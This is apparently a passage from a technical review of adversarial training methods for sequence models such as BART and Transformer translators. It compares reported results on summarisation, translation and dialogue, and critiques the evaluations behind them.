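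The remaining possible explanation is the task. An XSum article has many acceptable summaries but only one reference. If the three-word example is a fair guide, the consistency loss should help most in such cases. In classification, where usually only one label is right, the NLL on perturbed embeddings works well even for pretrained models. With this loss, FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score on CoLA, a grammaticality test, from 67.6 to 71.1. But none of these studies varied the task, the kind of perturbation and the pretraining separately, so the reason for AdvGen's success with the NLL is still unclear.

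### One AdvSeq training step

AdvSeq uses the NLL once, on the clean pair, and the consistency loss three times. A full training step looks like this:

1. Compute the first loss, $\mathcal{L}_o$, which is the NLL on the clean pair plus the consistency loss between the noisy and the clean predictions.
2. Backpropagate $\mathcal{L}_o$. Save half of the gradient for the parameters, $g_0=\tfrac12\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_o$.
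3. Use the gradients for the embeddings from the same backward pass to build both the AdvGrad pair and the article with swapped words.
4. Run BART on both samples. The decoder input for the swapped article is the clean one.
5. Compute the second loss, $\mathcal{L}_i+\mathcal{L}_e$. The first term is the consistency loss on the AdvGrad pair, and the second is the consistency loss on the swapped article. For tables of facts, $\mathcal{L}_e$ covers only the selected spans of the biography.
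6. Backpropagate the second loss and add half of its gradient to the saved one: $g_1=g_0+\tfrac12\nabla_\theta(\mathcal{L}_i+\mathcal{L}_e)$.
7. Update the parameters once, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau g_1$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.

The published algorithm gives the last line as $\theta\leftarrow\tau g_1$, which would throw away the trained parameters. This must be a misprint.

Because the parameters stay the same until the last step, the procedure follows the gradient of a single sum:

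$$\tfrac12\big[\text{NLL}_{\text{clean}}+\mathrm{KL}_{\text{noise}}+\mathrm{KL}_{\text{AdvGrad}}+\mathrm{KL}_{\text{AdvSwap}}\big]$$

All four terms have the same weight, and their common factor of a half only scales the update. Wu and colleagues do not report trying other weights, although the weights determine how much training favors stable predictions over matching the reference.

The formulas also don't show whether the clean prediction in the second loss is a fixed target or is also adjusted to reduce the loss. If it is adjusted, BART could reduce the loss partly by making its clean prediction more like the disturbed one. The reported number of forward passes suggests that the target is fixed. AdvSeq makes three extra passes, one for the noisy pair and one for each of the two samples, so none of them reruns the clean pair.

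### FreeLB, FreeAT and SMART

The idea of saving the first gradient comes from FreeLB. Ordinary PGD training makes $K$ backward passes to find a perturbation and one more to update the model. The passes in the search could also provide the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost, but PGD training doesn't use it. Zhu and colleagues keep it. FreeLB starts from random noise $\delta_0$ and adds up the parameter gradients as the search goes on:

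$$g_t=g_{t-1}+\frac1K\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_{t-1}),y\big),\qquad t=1,\dots,K$$

After $K$ steps, the algorithm updates the model once with $g_K$. This is equivalent to training on a batch $K$ times as large, containing $K$ differently perturbed copies of each text, hence the name "free large-batch". The model trains on weak perturbations from early in the search as well as stronger ones from later. The perturbation in the first copy is only random noise, and the perturbation produced by the last step is never used for training.

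Like FreeLB with $K=2$, AdvSeq averages the gradients of two passes. But FreeLB uses the same NLL in both passes, whereas AdvSeq changes the loss between them and adds the swapped text to the second.

To test the benefit of accumulation, Zhu and colleagues searched for the perturbation that most increased the loss of fine-tuned RoBERTa models around examples the models had classified correctly. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, the median increase was 0.0102 after standard fine-tuning, 0.0057 after PGD training and 0.0036 after FreeLB. On CoLA, the model was about 20 times more sensitive after PGD training than after standard fine-tuning, but about four times less sensitive after FreeLB. Accumulation helped the classifiers, but the same procedure with the NLL barely helped BART, so accumulation alone does not explain AdvSeq's results.

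FreeAT saves even more computation by updating the model at every step of the search. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, developed it for images. It trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row, and each backward pass updates both the parameters and the perturbation. To keep the total cost about the same as that of ordinary training, it goes through the dataset only a fraction $1/m$ as often. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared it with a seven-step PGD search:

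| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a 20-step attack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| FreeAT, $m=8$ | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

FreeAT matched the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time, though both lost 8 to 9 points of accuracy on clean images. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training.

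Zhu and colleagues describe a drawback of FreeAT that they call the stale gradient problem. FreeAT computes each new perturbation for the model before an update, then trains the updated model on it, so the perturbation may no longer be the most harmful one. The concern is reasonable, but FreeAT had higher ROUGE scores than FreeLB on XSum. FreeAT also starts each new batch with the perturbation from the last one. This makes sense for images because they are all the same size and one perturbation can mislead a network on many of them. It makes less sense for text because articles differ in length and the tenth word of one is unrelated to the tenth word of the next.

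*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses a loss closer to AdvSeq's. It fine-tunes pretrained classifiers with the NLL on clean text plus a weighted consistency loss, the same two-way KL divergence as in AdvSeq. It also uses this divergence to find the perturbation, so the search needs no labels. Unlike FreeLB, SMART does not reuse the parameter gradients from the search.

It also has a part that AdvSeq lacks, a penalty on changing the model's predictions too much from one update to the next:

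$$\mu\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}_S\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\big),\qquad \tilde\theta_t=(1-\beta)\,\theta_t+\beta\,\tilde\theta_{t-1}$$

The reference model $\tilde\theta_t$ is a moving average of earlier versions of the model, with $\beta$ set to 0.99 early in training and 0.999 later. Both sides of this divergence use the same input but different parameters. Jiang and colleagues introduced the penalty to stop fine-tuning from overwriting what the model had learned in pretraining.

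With both parts, the accuracy of a small BERT model rose from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, but only from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, a similar task with 393,000. A regulariser would be expected to help more on a small dataset, where overfitting is more likely. XSum has about 204,000 training examples.

### Accounting for how the perturbation will respond

These methods treat the perturbation as a constant when they update the model. But the perturbation depends on the model's parameters, because the search for it uses the model's gradients. Zuo and colleagues' method, SALT, includes this dependence in the update. They describe it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and anticipates a follower's response. The leader chooses the parameters $\theta$, and the follower computes the perturbation $\delta(\theta)$.

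With $\ell$ for the ordinary loss, $\ell_v$ for the consistency loss and $\alpha$ for its weight, the gradient is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{F}}{d\theta}=\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}+\alpha\,\frac{\partial\ell_v}{\partial\theta}+\alpha\,\frac{\partial\ell_v}{\partial\delta}\,\frac{d\delta(\theta)}{d\theta}.$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first two terms. The last term is the product of how much the loss changes with the perturbation and how much the perturbation changes with the parameters.

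A model with one parameter shows the difference. Suppose it multiplies its input by $\theta$, and the consistency loss is the squared change in its output, $\ell_v=\theta^2\delta^2$. The search starts at $\delta_0=0.1$ and takes one gradient step of size 0.5, so

$$\delta(\theta)=\delta_0+0.5\cdot2\theta^2\delta_0=0.1\,(1+\theta^2).$$

At $\theta=1$ the perturbation $\delta$ is 0.2. Ordinary training holds $\delta$ constant, which gives a gradient of $2\theta\delta^2=0.08$. But a larger $\theta$ also produces a larger perturbation, which adds $2\theta^2\delta=0.4$ times $d\delta/d\theta=0.2$, or another 0.08. The loss therefore changes at a rate of 0.16, twice the gradient that ordinary training uses.

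This example leaves out the bound on the perturbation. Once the search reaches the bound, changing the parameters can alter the perturbation's direction but not its length, so the additional term is likely to matter less.

For a real network, SALT computes the term by differentiating through the steps of the search, a technique called unrolling. Zuo and colleagues used one step in all their translation experiments and perturbed both the source sentence and the decoder input. The first three columns are averages over three runs on datasets of 133,000 to 224,000 training pairs, and the last column is for a dataset of 4.5 million pairs.

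| Training | English–Vietnamese | German–English | French–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 30.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| FreeAT | 31.0 | 35.2 | 38.6 | 29.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 29.0 |
| SMART | 31.5 | 35.5 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| SALT | 32.8 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 29.6 |

On the three small datasets, SALT improves on SMART by more than SMART improves on the ordinary Transformer. The FreeLB row provides little evidence about the NLL, because Zuo and colleagues changed FreeLB into a regularisation method for these tests.

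They argue that ordinary methods can produce perturbations so strong that the model no longer fits clean data well. Two observations support this. When they fine-tuned BERT on two classification and similarity tasks, SALT had a lower loss than SMART on both training and held-out data. In German-English translation, increasing the bound from 0.01 to 0.5 steadily lowered SMART's BLEU score, while SALT tolerated a wide range of bounds.

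None of these translation models was pretrained, and Wu and colleagues did not try such an update on BART. It could apply only to the AdvGrad half of AdvSeq, because AdvSwap picks the best word from a list. A tiny change in the parameters rarely changes which word is picked, so the choice has no useful derivative.

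## Which side, which layer and how large a perturbation

AdvSeq and AdvGen both perturb the decoder input as well as the source text, and both teams tested how much each side contributes. Wu and colleagues removed one of AdvGrad's two perturbations at a time on XSum:

| Perturbed in training | ROUGE-L | FactCC | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (standard fine-tuning) | 36.88 | 23.64 | 45.89 |
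| Article only | 37.47 | 24.56 | 47.56 |
| Decoder input only | 37.70 | 23.85 | 47.75 |
| Both | 37.81 | 23.49 | 47.82 |

Perturbing both the article and the decoder input raises ROUGE-L by 0.93 points. Perturbing only the decoder input raises it by 0.82 points, and perturbing only the article raises it by 0.59. The two gains largely overlap, since adding the article's perturbation to the decoder's brings only another 0.11 points. FactCC is highest when only the article is perturbed, and with both perturbations it falls slightly below its score under standard fine-tuning. QuestEval, which also checks summaries against the article, does not drop, so it isn't clear that perturbing the decoder input makes summaries less faithful.

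Cheng and colleagues found a larger difference between the sides when they trained AdvGen from Chinese to English. All four of these models include the language-model losses:

| Words replaced in training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 45.08 |
| Source only | 45.23 |
| Decoder input only | 46.26 |
| Both | 46.95 |

Replacing only source words adds 0.15 points, and replacing only decoder words adds 1.18. Replacing both adds 1.87, more than the sum of the separate gains, so the two sides reinforce each other here. Cheng and colleagues report a 1.87-point drop from removing the decoder perturbation, but that is the drop from removing both perturbations. Removing only the decoder perturbation lowers the score by 1.72 points.

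Both experiments favour the decoder side, whereas in Sato and colleagues' Transformer most of the gain came from the encoder side. The comparisons are also not quite fair, because the two sides receive different amounts of perturbation. AdvGen replaced 25% of the source words but 50% of the decoder input words. In AdvGrad, the amounts again depend on what the bound of 0.2 applies to. If it applies to a whole text, each token of a 400-token article moves by about $0.2/\sqrt{400}=0.01$ and each token of a 25-token summary by about $0.2/\sqrt{25}=0.04$, so the decoder input receives four times as much perturbation per token.

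### Why the decoder side may matter more

The usual explanation is exposure bias. In training, the decoder continues from reference text, but at inference it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Perturbing the decoder input gives it some training on imperfect input.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found evidence that exposure bias contributes to invented content. They trained a German-English translator on medical text and tested it on law, IT, the Koran and film subtitles. About a third of its translations were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, it translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it."

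They then compared the model's probabilities for correct translations and for random medical sentences of the same length. On the unfamiliar text, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable. Little therefore steers a decoder back to the source once it has started badly.

As a remedy, Wang and Sennrich used minimum risk training, in which the model generates several translations and learns to make those with higher BLEU more probable. This reduced the share of unrelated translations from 33% to 26% and raised BLEU on the unfamiliar text from 11.2 to 12.0. On medical text, BLEU barely changed, from 58.9 to 58.8. If decoder perturbations work in a similar way, tests on familiar text may understate their benefit.

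Other measurements suggest that exposure bias is a smaller problem. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a language model continue openings that came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself. If the model's own mistakes were making its later text worse, the continuations of real openings should have been much better. The BLEU scores of the two sets differed by less than 1%, and the difference did not grow with longer openings. Real openings raised BLEU by only 6% to 10% over openings with shuffled words, so the model could recover from badly damaged text.

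But this score measures whether a continuation resembles real text, not whether it is true to a source. A summary that begins by saying that two aeroplanes crashed can continue in fluent English and still be wrong throughout. He et al.'s model also had no source text to return to or ignore.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a small multimodal model with the larger model it had learned to imitate. The total divergence between their predictions was greater when the small model continued its own text than when it continued the reference, and the difference grew with length. However, because the divergence is summed over tokens, the difference would grow even if the gap between the two conditions were the same at every token, so the result does not show that mistakes compound.

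Exposure bias is a plausible reason for the decoder side's larger contribution, but neither AdvSeq's nor AdvGen's experiment isolates it, because both compare only the quality of finished outputs. A direct test would train models with and without decoder perturbations, then measure how well each continues from its own text and from the reference. Exposure bias also explains AdvGen's gain better than AdvGrad's. AdvGen inserts wrong words, including some to which the translation model gives high probability, while AdvGrad makes small shifts in embeddings that do not much resemble a decoder's mistakes. AdvGrad's gain may come more from ordinary regularisation.

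### Which layer

A perturbation can also enter the network after the embeddings. Wu and colleagues moved AdvGrad's perturbation on one side of BART, the encoder or the decoder, to higher layers while keeping the other side's perturbation on the embeddings. They tested every second one of the 12 layers on each side. In both cases, ROUGE-L on XSum rose until layer 8 and then fell. By this measure, layer 8 was a better place for the perturbation than the embeddings, where AdvSeq normally puts it.

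Perturbing the output of the decoder's last layer lowered ROUGE-L sharply. Only the final word prediction follows this layer, so no later layer can use the article or the rest of the summary to correct the perturbed vector. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the decoder's last vector and $W$ the weights that turn it into word scores, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by $W\delta$. Training can still reduce the consistency loss by making the scores less sensitive to $\mathbf{h}$, but that could also weaken useful distinctions between words.

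Perturbing the decoder's last vectors can be useful with a different loss. In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Conditional Text Generation*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2020) fine-tuned a small T5 model and perturbed these vectors to make the reference text as unlikely as possible. But they treated the result as a wrong answer, using a contrastive loss that moves the overall representation of the reference closer to that of the source and pushes the perturbed version away from the source.

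The perturbed vectors for "Hillary's struggle was more attractive" decode to "Thearies' battle fight has attractive appealing", so it makes sense to treat them as wrong answers. On XSum, adding these wrong answers raised ROUGE-L from 29.16 to 30.74, compared with 29.76 for R3F, which trains the model to ignore random noise. On Romanian-English translation, the wrong answers alone raised BLEU by only 0.12 points. The full method raised it by 1.53 points, but most of that gain depended on a further set of perturbed vectors that kept the reference's meaning and served as right answers.

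Wu and colleagues also tried a second gradient step on the decoder side. It helped at layers 0, 2 and 4, but at layers 6, 8 and 10 it made no difference or lowered the score. The second step mostly changes the perturbation's direction, since each step has length 0.4 and the perturbation is limited to length 0.2. If the new gradient is at right angles to the first perturbation, projection leaves a component of 0.18 along the new gradient and 0.09 along the first perturbation. A better direction should matter more in the lower layers, because more of the network lies between the perturbation and the loss, so the first gradient predicts the final effect less accurately. This would explain why the second step helped in the lower layers, but not why it sometimes lowered the score in the higher ones.

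Two studies of decoder-only models agree in part:

- Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, used adversarial perturbations to make Qwen3-8B refuse harmful requests. When they perturbed one layer at a time, layers 8 to 16, in the middle of the network, worked best. The embeddings and the final layers worked much less well. Perturbing the embeddings and four layers together reached the same level of safety in fewer training steps than any single layer.
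- *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026) covers random noise in reinforcement learning. Noise in all layers gave the highest average accuracy, noise in a narrow band of layers was worse, and noise only in the final word scores was worst.

The end of the network is a poor place to add perturbations in all three studies, despite their different aims. Their results are less consistent on whether the middle is best.

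### A study that measures robustness by layer

Wu and colleagues judged the layers by summaries of unmodified articles, so they did not test where to perturb for protection against altered input. Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where to Defend?* on DeepSC, an encoder-decoder that sends sentences over a noisy radio link. The transmitter encodes a sentence and compresses each token's vector from 128 numbers to 16, and the receiver reconstructs the sentence from the noisy signal.

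This setting is very different from BART's. DeepSC has three encoder and three decoder layers and was trained from scratch on parliamentary debates, using sentences of at most 30 tokens. The only correct output is the input sentence. The attacker also adds perturbations inside the transmitter instead of changing words.

Slim and colleagues perturbed the embeddings, the encoder's output and the compressed vectors. They used PGD, changing each number by at most 0.3, and gave the clean and perturbed NLL equal weight in training. These are the results on European Parliament debates over a channel with constant signal strength. BLEU here counts only single words and runs from 0 to 1.

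| Place | BLEU under attack, ordinary model | BLEU under attack, after training at that place | Change in BLEU on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.71 | 0.85 | −0.09 |
| Encoder output | 0.10 | 0.64 | −0.26 |
| Compressed vectors | 0.96 | at most 0.02 higher | almost none |

Training at the encoder's output recovers the most BLEU but also loses the most on clean text. It gives no protection against attacks that enter earlier, and the model scored 0.44 lower than the ordinary one when the attack moved to the embeddings. Training at the embeddings raised BLEU under an encoder attack by 0.62, more than the 0.54 from training at the encoder itself. This is probably because a perturbation at the embeddings passes through every later layer, so all of them train on disturbed input, while the layers before an encoder perturbation see only clean input. Training at both places kept most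 of the gain under encoder attacks and greatly reduced the failure under embedding attacks. All these differences were smaller with a fluctuating signal.

A changed word enters BART at the embeddings. If BART behaves like DeepSC, moving the perturbation to layer 8 could improve summaries of unaltered articles but protect less well against altered ones. Wu and colleagues did not report robustness by layer, so the question is open.

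The same $\epsilon$ can also be a mild perturbation at one layer and a severe one at another. Slim and colleagues estimate its strength at a place with vectors $\mathbf{Z}$ by

$$s=\epsilon\,\|\nabla_{\mathbf{Z}}L\|_1,$$

the largest first-order rise in the loss when no number changes by more than $\epsilon$. For a gradient of (3, 4) and an $\epsilon$ of 0.3, it is $0.3\times(3+4)=2.1$. The estimate ranked the three places in the same order as the actual attacks. That is limited support, since a random ranking of three places would be right one time in six.

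For AdvGrad's Euclidean bound, the corresponding estimate is $\epsilon\|\nabla_{\mathbf{Z}}L\|_2$. Wu and colleagues do not mention adjusting $\epsilon$ between layers, so layer 8 may have done best partly because 0.2 happened to be a suitable strength there.

### How large a perturbation

For swapped words, the size of the perturbation is the share of words replaced. Cheng and colleagues varied this share on both sides of AdvGen and measured BLEU on their Chinese-English validation set:

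| Source words replaced | Decoder: 0% | Decoder: 25% | Decoder: 50% | Decoder: 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.08 | 46.19 | 46.26 | 46.14 |
| 25% | 45.23 | 46.72 | 46.95 | 46.52 |
| 50% | 44.25 | 45.34 | 45.39 | 45.94 |
| 75% | 44.18 | 44.98 | 45.35 | 45.37 |

The top-left score comes from their ablation, because the published grid has 44.59 there, the score of a model without the language-model losses.

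Replacing half of the source words instead of a quarter lowers AdvGen's BLEU by 0.6 to 1.6 points, but on the decoder side BLEU hardly changes between 25% and 75% replacement. Cheng and colleagues call AdvGen relatively insensitive to these settings, which is true only of the decoder side. The difference makes sense because the source determines the correct translation, so the reference is probably no longer right when half the source words are different. The model can still work out the answer from the source when the decoder input is damaged, and training may teach it to rely on the source more.

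For perturbed embeddings in AdvSeq, Wu and colleagues report only one size. A clearer picture of the effect of size comes from Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, who used adversarial training to reduce bias in summaries by BART-large and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the article into a sequence of vectors $\mathbf{e}$.
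2. The decoder predicts the reference summary, which gives the NLL and its gradient with respect to $\mathbf{e}$.
3. One step of the fast gradient sign method gives the perturbed vectors, $\mathbf{e}'=\mathbf{e}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\mathbf{e}}L)$.
4. The decoder predicts the reference again from $\mathbf{e}'$, and the encoder and decoder are both updated on this second loss alone.

Unlike AdvSeq, AdvSumm has no loss on the clean article and no consistency loss. Gupta and colleagues tested four perturbation sizes with Flan-T5 on a dataset that pairs left-wing, right-wing and centrist reports of the same event with a neutral summary. They measured political slant by adding up dictionary ratings of the emotional intensity, or arousal, of the words in each summary.

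| $\epsilon$ | ROUGE-1 | Total arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.81 | 3.26 |
| 0.001 | 44.38 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 41.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 14.52 | 0.45 |

Gupta and colleagues chose 0.01 as the best compromise, which cuts arousal by about three quarters and lowers ROUGE by 3.74 points. At 0.1, the summaries have the best arousal score but little in common with the references. An empty summary would score zero on arousal, so some of the improvement at 0.01 may come from shorter or less informative summaries rather than more neutral ones.

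Mixing in a clean loss does not always prevent such a collapse. When Slim and colleagues trained DeepSC's encoder to classify film reviews, perturbing the embeddings with an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 reduced accuracy on clean text from 83% to 49%, because the model gave every review the same label. They suggest that 0.1 or less might have worked. Merzouk and colleagues, by contrast, got steadily better results as they increased a Euclidean bound, with little gain beyond 1, and settled on 6. A perturbation size that is safe for one model, layer and task is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

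### Invented nationalities and the cost in ROUGE

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a model's summaries assign people nationalities based on their names. They fine-tuned the models on XSum, then had them summarize about 72,000 articles in which other researchers had replaced a person's name with one typical of another country. In one example, BART's summary described a footballer as Indian when his name was Ram Gupta and as Vietnamese when it was Minh Nguyen. The error rate is the share of summaries that give a different nationality from the article.

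The comparison includes back-translation, which here means translating the training articles into German and back to get paraphrases. These double the size of the training set.

| Model and training | ROUGE-1 on XSum | Wrong nationality, all names | Wrong nationality, Asian names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 43.45 | 5.61% | 13.41% |
| BART, back-translation | 41.91 | 3.96% | 8.69% |
| BART, AdvSumm | 40.02 | 1.76% | 4.42% |
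| Flan-T5 | 39.99 | 0.76% | 2.39% |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 37.86 | 0.72% | 2.33% |

AdvSumm removes more than two thirds of BART's errors, but it also lowers BART's ROUGE-1 score on ordinary, unaltered articles by 3.43 points, or about 8%. Gupta and colleagues describe the scores as similar, though they also acknowledge a trade-off. But the loss is about twice the 1.71-point gap between the best and worst ROUGE-1 scores in Wu and colleagues' comparison of ten ways to train BART on XSum.

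Back-translation lowers the error rate by 1.65 percentage points and ROUGE-1 by 1.54 points, while AdvSumm lowers them by 3.85 and 3.43. Both therefore remove about 1.1 percentage points of errors per ROUGE-1 point lost. The error rate would also fall if the summaries simply mentioned nationality less often. Flan-T5 rarely made the mistake to begin with, and AdvSumm barely reduces its errors while lowering its ROUGE score by 2.13 points.

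On political slant, AdvSumm had a clearer advantage over back-translation. It lowered BART's total arousal from 2.09 to 0.92, while back-translation raised it slightly to 2.17. But AdvSumm's ROUGE-1 was lower, at 43.01 compared with 46.51 for back-translation, which Gupta and colleagues call a slight dip.

AdvGrad, by comparison, raised BART's ROUGE-1 on XSum by 0.93 points. The missing clean loss is an obvious possible cause of AdvSumm's drop in performance, since Michel and colleagues found that mixing in clean sentences restored the quality of their translations. But AdvSumm also perturbs a different layer, changes every number by the same amount and trains towards the reference instead of the clean prediction. Gupta and colleagues did not vary these choices separately, so the drop cannot be attributed to the size of the perturbation alone.

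## What the training changes in robustness and output quality

AdvSumm reduced BART's errors about nationality but also lowered its ROUGE scores. AdvSeq and AdvGen aim to avoid that trade-off by improving both a model's robustness to altered input and its output for ordinary input. Both papers test both effects, but AdvSeq gives much more detailed evidence for better output than for robustness.

### AdvSeq on attacked input

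Wu and colleagues ran four systems, including AdvSeq, on inputs that their word-by-word search had altered. They report that AdvSeq lost the least quality and had the best scores on almost every measure. In the dialogue task, its Hit@1 did not fall, while BART's fell by two points. They write that the result holds on three tasks, though their chart covers only dialogue and summarisation.

The published examples suggest that this comparison was unfair to BART. Each example shows one altered input with the outputs of both BART and AdvSeq, but the search had kept only swaps that lowered BART's BLEU score. Suppose two equally fragile models each get worse after one swap in five, independently of each other. A search against the first model keeps only the swaps that hurt it, and the second model gets worse after only about a fifth of those, so it looks far more robust. If Wu and colleagues reused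 the same inputs for every system, as the examples suggest, AdvSeq's lead over BART is partly an effect of this selection. Its lead over other defended models would be better evidence, because the search targeted none of them.

The test also uses a kind of word swap that AdvSeq had already trained on, since both the attack and AdvSwap replace words with their neighbours in the embedding space. Testing AdvSeq on misspellings, paraphrases or SummAttacker's context-dependent replacements would show whether the protection extends to other kinds of changes.

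In the example about the internet court in Hangzhou, BART's summary placed the court in South Korea after the attack, while AdvSeq's still placed it in China. But AdvSeq's summaries from before and after the attack may both be wrong, because they call China the first country to open such a court. The published part of the article doesn't include this claim, and it mentions an online tribunal already operating in Canada.

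The biographies show the same limits. AdvSeq made up a debut album released in 2006 when given the altered table about the musician. It gave the same unsupported birthplaces as BART for both versions of the diplomat's table, but left out the university education that BART had invented. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that AdvSeq makes fabricated details less common without removing their cause.

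### Noisy sentences in translation

Cheng and colleagues tested AdvGen on noise generated independently of the translation models. For each sentence in their Chinese-English validation set, they made 100 versions by replacing a fixed share of the words with others that had similar embeddings. A language model then picked the most natural version. All the models had to translate the same noisy sentences, which avoids the selection problem in AdvSeq's test. But this noise is milder than an attack, and Cheng and colleagues had also used the validation set to choose AdvGen's settings.

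The table compares AdvGen with an ordinary Transformer, training on perturbed embeddings, and the 2018 adversarial stability training, which replaces words at random. The first four columns are BLEU scores against the reference. Agreement is the BLEU score of a model's translations of the noisy sentences, measured against its own translations of the clean sentences.

| Training | Clean | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 15% replaced | Share of BLEU lost at 15% | Agreement at 15% |
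|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 | 41.54 | 38.84 | 35.71 | 19.9% | 52.50 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 45.11 | 42.11 | 39.39 | 36.44 | 19.2% | 53.51 |
| Stability training | 45.78 | 42.90 | 40.58 | 38.46 | 16.0% | 56.11 |
| AdvGen | 46.95 | 44.20 | 41.71 | 39.89 | 15.0% | 60.70 |

With 15% of the words replaced, AdvGen scores 4.18 BLEU points higher than the ordinary model. It already scores 2.36 points higher on clean text, so the other 1.82 points come from losing less to the noise. Training with perturbed embeddings hardly reduces the BLEU lost to noise. Stability training achieves most of AdvGen's reduction in the share of BLEU lost, though AdvGen's translations change less.

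High agreement is good only if the translation should have stayed the same. It should have in one published example, where the noise replaces one Chinese word for "close" with another in a sentence about relations between China and Russia. The ordinary model then replaces the countries' names with "the two countries", while AdvGen keeps the names and only changes "reflects" to "embodied". But words with similar embeddings can differ in meaning, as "he" and "she" do, and then a correct translation has to change. A model that ignored the replaced words would have high agreement in both cases.

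Michel and colleagues tested whether the constraint on meaning matters in training. Their French results, in which letter swaps helped and unrestricted word swaps did not, also hold for Czech and German. When every training sentence contained letter swaps, the share of chrF lost under a letter-swap attack fell from 24.1% to 16.5% for Czech and from 24.9% to 17.2% for German. With equal weight on clean sentences, it fell only to about 20% in both languages. Training on unrestricted swaps increased the chrF loss by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points in all three languages. It also lowered BLEU on clean text by 1.3 to 1.6 points when training included no clean sentences, whereas letter swaps changed it by less than 0.2 points.

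This supports keeping the meaning intact, but the protection may be narrow. These translation models had a fixed vocabulary of 40,000 whole words and represented every letter-swapped word with the same unknown-word marker, so they may mainly have learned to translate around a missing word. Michel and colleagues compare the training to word dropout, which hides random words. They tested the trained models only against letter swaps, so the results do not show how the models would handle a real but wrong word, such as "accident" in place of "injuries".

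### Quality on unaltered input

Wu and colleagues compared how AdvSeq and several other ways of fine-tuning BART perform on ordinary input. The other methods include CLIFF, which trains the model to tell correct summaries from corrupted ones, and SSTIA, which mixes other words into the decoder input. The table gives the results on XSum and CNN/DM.

| Training | XSum ROUGE-L | XSum FactCC | XSum QuestEval | CNN/DM ROUGE-L | CNN/DM FactCC | CNN/DM QuestEval |
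|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 36.88 | 23.64 | 45.89 | 40.79 | 76.09 | 51.15 |
| CLIFF | 36.43 | 23.51 | 45.45 | 41.02 | 75.66 | 50.47 |
| R3F | 37.24 | 26.10 | 45.83 | 41.00 | 76.64 | 51.14 |
| SSTIA | 37.50 | 23.89 | 46.05 | 41.57 | 71.69 | 51.20 |
| AdvGrad | 37.81 | 23.49 | 47.82 | 41.36 | 75.06 | 50.67 |
| AdvSwap | 37.21 | 24.70 | 47.25 | 41.35 | 74.46 | 51.21 |
| AdvSeq | 37.69 | 24.67 | 47.61 | 41.79 | 72.43 | 51.50 |

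AdvSeq raises ROUGE-L by 0.81 points on XSum and 1.00 on CNN/DM. SSTIA, which uses no adversarial search, achieves more than three quarters of each gain. On XSum, AdvGrad alone beats the full AdvSeq on all three ROUGE scores, so adding swapped words did not help. On CNN/DM, AdvSeq beats each of its parts by more than 0.4 ROUGE-L points.

AdvSeq raises both measures of faithfulness on XSum, QuestEval by 1.72 points and FactCC by 1.03. On CNN/DM, it raises QuestEval by only 0.35 points and lowers FactCC by 3.66, from 76.09 to 72.43. Wu and colleagues write that AdvGrad and AdvSwap each improve QuestEval on both datasets, but AdvGrad lowers it on CNN/DM.

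Wu and colleagues give more weight to QuestEval because earlier research found that it agrees better with human judgement. The fall in FactCC still needs an explanation, because of the ten training methods they compared on CNN/DM, the four with the highest ROUGE-L have the four lowest FactCC scores. FactCC may give higher scores to sentences that stay close to the article's wording, so that a model that rewords more scores lower without making more mistakes. Or the summaries may have become less faithful. Wu and colleagues do not report how much each model copied, and their human evaluation leaves out CNN/DM.

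On WIKIPERSON, AdvSeq raised PARENT from 56.40 to 57.33 and lowered BLEU from 31.30 to 30.37. The drop in BLEU is less concerning because a model that stops making up facts will match the dataset's imperfect references less often.

For dialogue, the first three columns are perplexities:

| Training | Reference reply | Consistent replies | Contradictory replies | Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 10.9 | 22.2 | 16.1 | 36.5 |
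| SSTIA | 10.7 | 24.3 | 18.4 | 40.9 |
| AdvSeq | 9.8 | 21.0 | 15.9 | 38.7 |

AdvSeq made consistent replies more likely, but it also made contradictory ones slightly more likely. All three models still assigned higher likelihood to contradictory replies than to consistent ones on average. Wu and colleagues explain that AdvSeq trains only on factually consistent samples, so it doesn't learn to reject contradictions. SSTIA had a better Hit@1 than AdvSeq, though both did worse than random choice.

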